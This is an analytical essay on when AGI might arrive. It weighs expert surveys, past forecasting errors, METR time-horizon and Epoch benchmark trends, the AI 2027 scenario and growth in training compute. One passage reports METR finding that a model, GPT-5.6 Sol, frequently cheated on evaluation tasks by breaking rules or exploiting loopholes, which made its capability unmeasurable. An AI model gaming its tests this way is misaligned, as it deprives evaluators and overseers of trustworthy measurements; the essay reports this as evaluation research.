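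Panellists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which they expected this if it happened. The Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 80 per cent and 2050, with a quarter of the probability falling by 2039 and three quarters by 2065. The superforecasters' medians were 80 per cent and 2047.

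The 2050 date assumes that the event happens. Allowing for the 20 per cent chance that it never does, the chance by 2050 is 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50 per cent only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, which gives a date of about 2057. Combining medians from different people this way is rough, but it shows that "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates their forecasts.

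Panellists were also forecasting a vote, so someone could expect AGI in 2040 but expect colleagues to argue about it until 2050. Questions of this type are easy to misreport. After criticism from readers, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected an error about one of them in its first report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*.

The LEAP date is eight years later than the AI Impacts date, even though LEAP's event should be easier to reach. AI Impacts asks about every task, including plumbing and surgery, whereas LEAP leaves out physical work. LEAP's respondents had also seen 16 more months of rapid progress, which might have been expected to make their date earlier. The need for a majority verdict and the high professional standard may explain part of the gap, and the choice of respondents may explain some of the rest.

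Members of the public and laboratory leaders who volunteer forecasts tend to give earlier dates. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter and revise predictions, the median for general AI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues, and stood at October 2032 in July 2026. Hassabis's latest range ends in 2029. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of its panel's forecasts predicted far less progress than laboratory leaders did. Leaders' access to unreleased systems is a reason to listen to them, but they also raise money on the strength of their predictions.

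### Predictions that came too early

Today's forecasts of AGI can't be checked yet, but the deadlines of many older AI forecasts have passed. In 1957 Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Marvin Minsky expected in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps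 ten, but hospitals are still hiring radiologists.

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. A forecast of about twenty years is convenient because it is close enough to attract interest and far enough away that few people will remember it when it falls due.

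The finding that predictions cluster 15 to 25 years ahead is weaker than its reputation. Nearly two thirds of the predictions fell outside that band. The dataset includes only public forecasts that the collectors happened to find, and Armstrong and Sotala had to reduce many vague statements to a single year. A prediction made in 2010 for 15 to 25 years ahead falls due between 2025 and 2035, so the later forecasts in the dataset have not yet failed.

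In the AI Impacts surveys, the predicted date for human-level AI became 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, and the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. If human-level AI were always predicted to be twenty years away, the date would have become a year later every year. The 2024 answer does fall inside Armstrong and Sotala's band, but the 2016 answer was further out. This does not make the 2024 answer right, but it is a reason not to dismiss it as the usual twenty years.

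### Driverless cars and the last few per cent

Self-driving cars are a good recent example of forecasts that were broadly right about the technology but wrong about the timing. In 2015 Chris Urmson, the head of Google's project, said his team was determined that his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in commercial ride services by 2021. Elon Musk told Tesla's investors in April 2019 that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

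In October 2020 Waymo, the successor to Google's project, opened a driverless service to the general public in part of the Phoenix area. Ford later abandoned its plan. By the end of 2025 Waymo was providing several hundred thousand paid driverless trips a week across Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Baidu ran a comparable service in Wuhan and other Chinese cities, and Tesla had started a much smaller one in Austin. Robotaxis thus arrived some years later than forecast, and only in selected places.

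Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who ran Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, explained the delay to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time is the first nine. Each further nine, from 90 to 99 per cent and then to 99.9, takes about as much work as the first. He reckoned that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there.

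- Rare failures are slow to find. If a situation arises once in a million miles, a company must drive about a million miles, or build a good simulation, to meet it once.
- Proof takes even longer. If the true failure rate is *p* per mile, the chance of *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For that chance to fall to 5 per cent, *n* must be about 3/*p*. American drivers have roughly one death per 80 million miles, so showing with 95 per cent confidence that a car is at least as safe would take about 240 million miles without a death.
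- Errors compound. A job of 100 steps, each of which succeeds 99 per cent of the time, succeeds as a whole only 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) if no one corrects the errors. At 99.9 per cent per step, the figure is 90 per cent.

The compounding applies directly to AI agents, and Karpathy told Patel that agents able to do an employee's job were about a decade away. He listed several things they lacked, including continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring lasting skills after deployment. He thought these problems were hard but solvable, and he said he based the ten years on a feel for how long such problems take to solve, not on a formula.

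Driving is an extreme case, though, because a collision cannot be undone. A coding agent can run the tests, discard a bad change and try again, so it can be useful at a lower level of reliability. The comparison with driving fits best where a mistake is serious and hard to detect or reverse, as in surgery or the control of a power station.

Robotaxis also don't resolve LeCun's complaint that AI can't learn to drive as quickly as a teenager. A 17-year-old learns in a few dozen hours and can then manage in an unfamiliar town, whereas Waymo needed many millions of miles of experience and prepares each new area in advance. Long testing and gradual improvement can make a car reliable without giving it a teenager's ability to learn quickly. The experience with self-driving cars suggests that even if few breakthroughs remain, the engineering that follows them may take years.

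### Predictions that came too late

Pessimists have also been wrong, and more recently. In March 2022 Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in the magazine *Nautilus*, that enlarging neural networks would not by itself produce trustworthy or general intelligence. He wrote that the observed relation between network size and performance was not a law of nature and might stop holding, and that researchers should combine networks with programs that manipulate symbols. Within about a year OpenAI had released ChatGPT and then GPT-4, which was far more capable than its predecessor.

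If Marcus's title meant that progress was about to stop, it was wrong. His text is harder to judge. Language models still invent facts and fail unpredictably, as he said they would. Developers also did much more than make models larger. They added reinforcement learning on checkable problems and harnesses that let a model run ordinary computer code, which is symbol manipulation. Marcus counts this as support for his view. His critics answer that neural networks remain at the centre of every leading system and that nothing resembling a wall appeared. Because both sides can claim the forecast, it is weak evidence for either, as are the many optimistic forecasts that specify no measurable event.

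Numerical forecasts are easier to judge, and several have been too low. Experts predicted that the best AI score for 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test built from programming contests, would be 14 per cent, but AI systems reached 33 per cent.

In the spring 2026 wave of its LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what time horizon, at 80 per cent success on software tasks, the best AI would reach by the end of the year, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of December. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos, so more than four fifths of the expected rise had come within three weeks.

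Researchers have also misjudged the order in which abilities would arrive. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. Grace and colleagues note that in July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils. AI systems have since proved new theorems, decades ahead of the forecast. LEAP's experts were more optimistic about mathematics in 2025. Their median forecast was a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of open questions that each carry a million-dollar reward.

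These low forecasts do not offset the failures of Simon and Minsky, who were too optimistic about general ability, because the low forecasts were wrong mostly about particular tests. Both errors can happen at once, since developers can often master a fixed test faster than outsiders expect, while abilities that no test captures improve more slowly. A string of beaten benchmark forecasts is therefore good evidence that benchmark forecasts are too low, but weaker evidence that a 2050 date for AGI is too late.

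### Asking what is missing

Asking experts for dates is an indirect way to learn how many ideas they think AI still needs. A researcher may allow twenty years for engineering even if they think everything necessary is already known, or expect two missing discoveries to be made next year. A few surveys have asked about the methods directly.

The best-known result comes from AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by the field's main scientific society. Of its respondents, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* gives the sample as 475 people, 67 per cent of them academics and 19 per cent from companies. The sample is small and mostly academic, and without knowing how many people were invited, readers cannot judge how well it represents the field.

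The survey question was also ambiguous. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* presented it as a question about adding computing power and data to current models, but "current AI approaches" could also cover reinforcement learning, harnesses and much else. Respondents who read it narrowly were rejecting a strategy that no leading laboratory was following by itself. Even on a broad reading, the answer is compatible with both sides of the argument. Hassabis, who suspects that scaling needs one or two breakthroughs to go with it, could give the same answer as someone who believes that twenty are missing. Another result does indicate what kind of idea respondents had in mind. According to The Decoder, 60 per cent thought that human-like reasoning would require at least half of the methods to be symbolic, which is close to what Marcus had recommended.

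In a survey that appeared in October 2026, the news site Cybernews put a more direct question to 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the results. The survey defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 52.4 per cent said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 per cent that current methods are enough, and 26.2 per cent that they may be. With so few people, random error alone is about ten percentage points either way. The fall from 76 per cent is not evidence of a trend, because the two surveys put different questions to different people.

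The same survey also asked when AGI would arrive. Of the respondents, 22.3 per cent said it already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent expected it in three to five years, a total of 66 per cent. Since 52.4 per cent said a fundamental breakthrough was needed, at least 18 per cent must have given both answers. Some researchers, then, evidently expect the missing discovery soon, as Hassabis does. Respondents' views on whether AGI needs a breakthrough therefore can't be used to infer how far off they think it is, or the reverse.

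AI Impacts has come closest to asking how much is left. It asked respondents what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they entered it, and projected the rest at the same speed. If a researcher thinks an area has covered a third of the distance in the ten years since they entered it, the rest would take up to twenty years, or less if the area had already made progress before then. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave when asked directly about high-level machine intelligence and far below the 93 years for full automation of labour. The method assumes steady progress, but 60 per cent of respondents said that their area had moved faster in the second half of their careers. It also assumes that what remains is more of the same kind of progress, which is wrong if the field still needs an idea that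 nobody has had.

Forecasts that count new ideas can give very different dates from those that don't. Among the published models that Grace and colleagues list, one based on the pace of new insights has a median date after the year 3000, while one based on the computing power needed to match biological brains gives 2052. Most researchers surveyed doubt that present methods are enough, but the questions did not cover how many new ideas are needed or how large they would have to be. The respondents' past forecasts also give little reason to trust any precise number they might have given.

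## Capability trends and the argument from momentum

Test results are the best evidence for the argument from momentum because they record what AI systems have already done, while surveys collect opinions about how far AI has to go. The evaluation group METR has found that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete has doubled every few months since 2019. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index, which has risen for years and began rising faster in 2024. On Epoch's hardest mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 per cent to nearly full marks in 14 months. METR and Epoch work separately and use different methods, so a flaw in one test is unlikely to explain why both measures have risen.

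Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, writes in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that for ten years critics have announced one limitation of deep learning after another and researchers have overcome them. METR's first study of long tasks contains a small example. In 12 of 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4, METR staff found that the model had kept repeating an action that did not work. They found this in only 2 of 32 failed attempts by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1 gave up too early more often than GPT-4 (16 cases against 8), but the tasks it failed were harder. The argument is that if general methods keep removing faults like this without anyone solving them individually, they will probably remove the remaining ones too.

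### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out a particular type of file from four filenames, takes a person about three seconds. One of the hardest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours.

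METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took an average (the geometric mean) of the successful times as each task's length. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that lacked a usable human time. Each AI agent then attempted every task about eight times, and a program marked the results. For each agent METR fitted a curve that relates the probability of success, *p*, to the task's length, *t*:

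*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A β of 0.86, for example, makes the 80 per cent horizon one fifth of the 50 per cent horizon. An agent with that β succeeds on about 88 per cent of tasks a tenth as long as its 50 per cent horizon, and about 12 per cent of tasks ten times as long as that horizon.

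OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Across all the models in the study, the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days).

In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger task set, Time Horizon 1.1. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the earlier set. Using models released since 2024, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days. It later corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March, reached at least 16 hours. People now usually quote a doubling time of four months, the figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon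 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 16 hours, not to how long an agent works unsupervised. Agents usually finish several times faster. The human times come from capable newcomers, who can be much slower than people familiar with the work. On repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The 50 per cent success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

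Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. They found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted an abstract measure of ability instead of hours, it followed METR's original line almost exactly, so the trend seems more reliable than hours as a unit of ability.

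### The Epoch Capabilities Index and FrontierMath

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method gives each AI system an ability and each test a difficulty, and chooses the values that best explain all the scores together. A common form is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β(ability − difficulty)

where *p* is again the probability of success. Because the method estimates everything jointly, Epoch can compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model even when the old tests are too easy for the new one, as long as models in between link the tests. Nguyen and Fithian point out the cost. Epoch does not tie its index to an outside unit such as human time, so it can combine many benchmarks, but nobody can say directly what one point is worth.

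GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the index in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The index therefore rose 16.5 points in the first 21 months and 24.7 in the next 21. Epoch estimates that growth in the best score sped up by about 90 per cent in April 2024, to roughly 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. With data up to September 2026, the newer rate is 14 points a year, so the index for public models sped up once and has since climbed steadily. The change came within months of the first reasoning models.

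According to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a rule of thumb is that about five index points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. By that rule, fifteen points a year is one doubling every four months and eight points a year is one every seven and a half months, close to METR's recent and original rates respectively. The rule comes from models in METR's sample, so the agreement is not independent confirmation, but it does show that a broad index and a software test have moved together.

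Progress may have accelerated a second time inside Anthropic, which keeps its own version of the index. METR found that since October 2025 this version had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The result depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi finds the acceleration convincing but concedes that public models alone could support the view that little changed apart from a jump at Mythos. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

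FrontierMath, also from Epoch, is a set of difficult mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, began in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, of which the best system solved about 5 per cent. In June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after addressing errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath problems across all levels. In September GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43, a score of 97.6 per cent. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

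The two percentages come from different problem sets, but the corrections cannot explain much of the rise. If about four in ten of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty, a system that could solve all the others would still have scored nearly 60 per cent in 2025.

### Extending the curve

Arguments that AGI is near usually extrapolate the trend in time horizons. Kwa and colleagues chose a target of one working month, or 167 hours, partly because new employees start being useful after about that long. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167 / 16), or about 3.4 doublings. Counting from March 2026, the horizon would reach the target in spring 2027 if it doubles every four months and in early 2028 if it doubles every seven. In March 2025, METR's central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029.

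An exponential is not the only curve that fits the data. Suppose the horizon follows a logistic curve, which rises like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling *C*:

*H*(*t*) = *C* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *t* is calendar time, *t*₀ is the date at which the horizon reaches half its ceiling, and *k* is the early growth rate. The growth rate at any moment is *k*(1 − *H*/*C*). When the horizon is at 5 per cent of its ceiling, growth is only 5 per cent slower than at the start, a difference too small to see on a noisy graph. The table shows both curves, fitted by least squares to the logarithms of five METR values, with the logistic ceiling set arbitrarily at 40 hours, one working week.

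| Date | Model | METR's value | Exponential | Levelling off at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hour | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 11.1 | 11.0 |
| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 15.5 | 14.2 |
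| September 2026 | | | 47 | 26 |
| May 2027 | | | 262 | 37 |

The exponential curve misses the measured values by about 13 per cent on average and the logistic curve by about 16 per cent, a difference far smaller than METR's uncertainty about any single model. The first three values predate METR's March correction, and the exponential's doubling time of 3.3 months rests on only five points. The two forecasts differ sevenfold by May 2027, and the logistic curve never reaches a working month.

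METR fits an exponential because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It adds that small changes in early data can greatly change the ceiling of a logistic curve. A ceiling of 400 hours would fit the five points about as well as one of 40. Kokotajlo and his colleagues prefer a curve steeper than an exponential. They reason that an AI able to outperform people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the curve must eventually shoot upwards if AGI arrives. This assumes that AGI is reachable along the curve, which the extrapolation is partly meant to establish. The data up to March 2026 fit all three shapes, and choosing among them requires knowing what drives the growth.

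### The first-step fallacy

Even a reliable curve may measure progress towards something other than general intelligence. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, revives the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism that early AI relied on the first-step fallacy, a term from the machine translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is the belief that every improvement in computer programs, however small, lies on one path to true AI. Dreyfus quoted his brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. People called IBM's chess computer Deep Blue a first step in an AI revolution, but better chess programs did not lead to programs that could do other things.

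The best reply to the objection that progress on narrow tasks need not lead to general intelligence is that recent progress has been broad. Deep Blue improved at one game, whereas a better language model is usually better in many fields at once. METR has also found similar exponential trends outside software, though with different time horizons. Improvement across many fields at once, if sustained for seven years, gives some reason to expect more.

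But the reply works only for abilities that the tests require. GPT-2, at two seconds, and Mythos Preview, at 16 hours, are nearly 15 doublings apart, and none of those doublings required a model to learn lasting skills on the job. Kokotajlo dismisses most supposed limits of deep learning, but he treats learning on the job as a plausible exception, along with data efficiency, the ability to learn from as little experience as people need. He writes that he would not be surprised if models had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level on these abilities, or if they were only a few years from reaching it.

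### Work that no program can mark

A program can score the results of all of METR's original tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that the same is true of the problems used in reinforcement learning. The tests are therefore concentrated on the kinds of tasks where the training method works best. Benchmark names can hide this selection. Mitchell describes how, after systems beat human scores on a "reading comprehension" test, headlines announced that computers were getting better than people at reading, although some systems had only exploited statistical patterns in the questions.

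Kwa and colleagues (2025) rated the longer tasks in their study on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both groups, with no plateau on the messier one. This is the best reply to the objection that the trend depends on which tasks were selected, though even the messier tasks were all scored automatically.

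Later evidence from work inside AI companies shows a much larger gap. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The 80 per cent horizon that he derives from benchmarks is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the difference arises because METR's task times are those of newcomers, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark extrapolations imply.

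Company figures at lower success rates support the trend more strongly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, gives the estimated success of its agents on the company's own research tasks.

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks (35 per cent) than they had on the shorter ones in March (23 per cent). The task length at a given success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's original trend. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Still, performance on real work does seem to be rising along with benchmark scores, though from a much lower level and more slowly where users need reliability.

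METR's newest results include tests of judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, updates METR's measurements and adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, writes that some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when models designed new evaluations for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised, and that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Because none of the evaluation designs were useful, there is as yet no upward trend to extrapolate for this kind of work. But a score of zero at one date is not evidence of a plateau, since the best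 models of 2022 would have scored zero on METR's eight-hour tasks.

### Success half the time

An employee who fails at half their assignments is not much use, and time horizons are much shorter at higher reliability. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80 per cent reliability were four to six times shorter than at 50 per cent. Mythos Preview fits this pattern, with a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 per cent and just over three hours at 80 per cent.

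The usual reply is that the two horizons grow at nearly the same speed, doubling every 204 and 207 days in the 2025 study, so reliability lags by a fixed interval. A fivefold gap is 2.3 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the 80 per cent horizon would reach today's 50 per cent level in about nine months.

The lag grows quickly as the required success rate rises, though. If the fitted curve with β at 0.86 held at higher success rates, the 99 per cent horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50 per cent one. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of sixteen hours would have a 99 per cent horizon of less than five minutes, which would take two and a half years to reach sixteen hours. This extrapolates far beyond the data. METR does not report 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones, and the results would be sensitive to a few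 broken tasks. It expects them to show a similar trend, but self-driving cars are a reason for caution about the last few per cent.

### Tests that run out

Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and FrontierMath Tier 4 did so in 14 months. They also note that researchers have documented contamination in widely used tests, meaning that test questions appear in a model's training data. FrontierMath raised a related worry from the start, because OpenAI paid for its development and had access to many of the problems. But AI systems have since proved new theorems, which leaked test questions cannot explain.

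Saturation is partly a sign of success, since it occurs because systems became good at the test, but a saturated test cannot measure further progress. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. This problem appeared in its first attempt to measure a stronger public model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

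METR (2026) reported that Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model it had tested on its standard harness. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that cheating here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting loopholes. R&D World gives METR's three results.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Sol's 50% time horizon |
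|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

On the first estimate, Sol was no better than Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and on the last it had already passed the working month. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. Defenders of the trend can fairly say that this reflects a failure of measurement rather than a lack of progress. But they still have no evidence from METR's original task set that the trend continued after March 2026, when the exponential and levelling-off curves begin to separate.

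Adding longer tasks may not completely fix the measurement. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume in advance that tasks longer than the current maximum of 30 hours will follow the same relation between difficulty and the time humans need. The new trend line could bend because of the tasks chosen, even if AI kept improving at the same rate.

In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reported a different kind of time horizon, for tasks that a model must answer directly, without writing out its reasoning. Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, but could have been anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because the model was close to saturating this test too. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra may have reached 30 minutes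 more than three years early.

### How AI 2027 has fared

The best-known forecast built on these trends is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research in 2027, and superintelligence follows soon afterwards. The group's model at the time put the median date for a "superhuman coder" at 2027 to 2028.

In December 2025 the group replaced that model, and its median forecast for full automation of coding moved to the early 2030s. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put his own median at mid-2032, with a 10% chance of full automation by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes the shift of three to five years mostly to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, and less to events since April. A forecast can therefore move by years because forecasters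 changed an assumption, even if the measured trend stayed the same.

The group graded its 2025 predictions in February 2026 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. At that pace, developments that the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three years.

Outside assessments of the scenario from November 2026 conflict. thezvi considers reality several months ahead of it, because METR found that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. Naam calculates that the scenario's task lengths for late 2026 are more than a hundred times the real ones, though he praises the forecasters for warning that benchmark times and real times might differ. thezvi is judging the speed of one company's research, while Naam is judging the length of task that an agent can complete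 reliably. Both could be right if agents are speeding up research by doing many short pieces of it under human direction. The scenario would then have been roughly right about the acceleration but badly wrong about how much agents could do by themselves.

### What the trend cannot supply

A capability curve can look smooth even when separate discoveries produced it. Larger pretraining runs raised scores first, then reinforcement learning did, and lately better harnesses have too. Reasoning models were a standard breakthrough, and the index rose faster in the period when they arrived. If progress at this rate requires another idea of that size every few years, extending the curve assumes that somebody will find each one on time.

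Those who trust the trend answer that this is why a long record matters. The doubling continued through each change of method, so the field seems to produce new ideas about as fast as it needs them. This reply is reasonable for the next year or two, especially as present methods are still yielding gains, but it is weaker for an ability that no past method has provided, because there is no earlier progress to extrapolate. Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who rely on METR's curve more than most forecasters, see a significant chance that growth in computing power, labour and other inputs will soon slow, which could slow the trend.

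## What keeps AI progress going and what could stop it

METR's measurements fit both a curve that keeps rising and one that levels off, so predicting which is right depends on what has driven the growth and how long it can last. The largest driver is compute, the amount of calculation developers can put into training models, testing ideas and serving customers. Compute requires money, chips and electricity, and using it also requires training data and researchers who know what to try.

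### How fast the inputs are growing

Most of the growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study that Google DeepMind commissioned. The figures for OpenAI, for the world's stock of compute and for the cloud companies are newer and come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 4 to 5 times |
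| Compute available to OpenAI | about 4 times |
| World's stock of AI compute | about 3 times |
| Training data for general-purpose models | 2.7 times |
| Electricity for frontier AI (projected) | 2.1 times |
| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies | 1.7 times |

Training runs can grow faster than the world's stock of chips only while each new run takes a larger share of that stock, and that share cannot exceed 100 per cent. In 2025 a frontier run used about 2.5 per cent of installed capacity. If runs grow 4.5 times a year and capacity 2.3 times, as Epoch AI then projected, the share nearly doubles every year and reaches 100 per cent in about five and a half years, early in 2031. If capacity triples every year instead, as it did in 2025, that takes about nine years, so the date of the limit is uncertain.

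The leading companies face the same constraint. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute can grow no faster than the industry's. Continued fourfold growth would then require AI capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps 1 trillion dollars in 2027. Even if spending only doubled each year, it would reach 8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8 per cent of present world output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has dramatically sped up economic growth by then.

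The latest figures in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, for October and November 2026, show no slowdown. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, while OpenAI's is tripling.

### Why steady progress needs exponential growth

AI needs such steep growth in compute because each further improvement costs more than the last. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that a model's average penalty for predicting text (the −log *p* of pretraining) falls as a small power of the compute *C* used in training:

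penalty ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the penalty by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. The table shows this for an imaginary model that starts with a penalty of 3 bits and costs 10 million dollars to train.

| Cost of training | Penalty (bits) | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 3.00 | |
| $100 million | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| $1 billion | 2.38 | 0.29 |
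| $10 billion | 2.12 | 0.26 |

The last step takes a hundred times as much compute as the first and reduces the penalty by less. Halving the penalty would take about a million times the compute (2^20). But if compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes only 1.4 years, so improvements arrive at a nearly steady pace. If it grows 50% a year, a tenfold increase takes 5.7 years.

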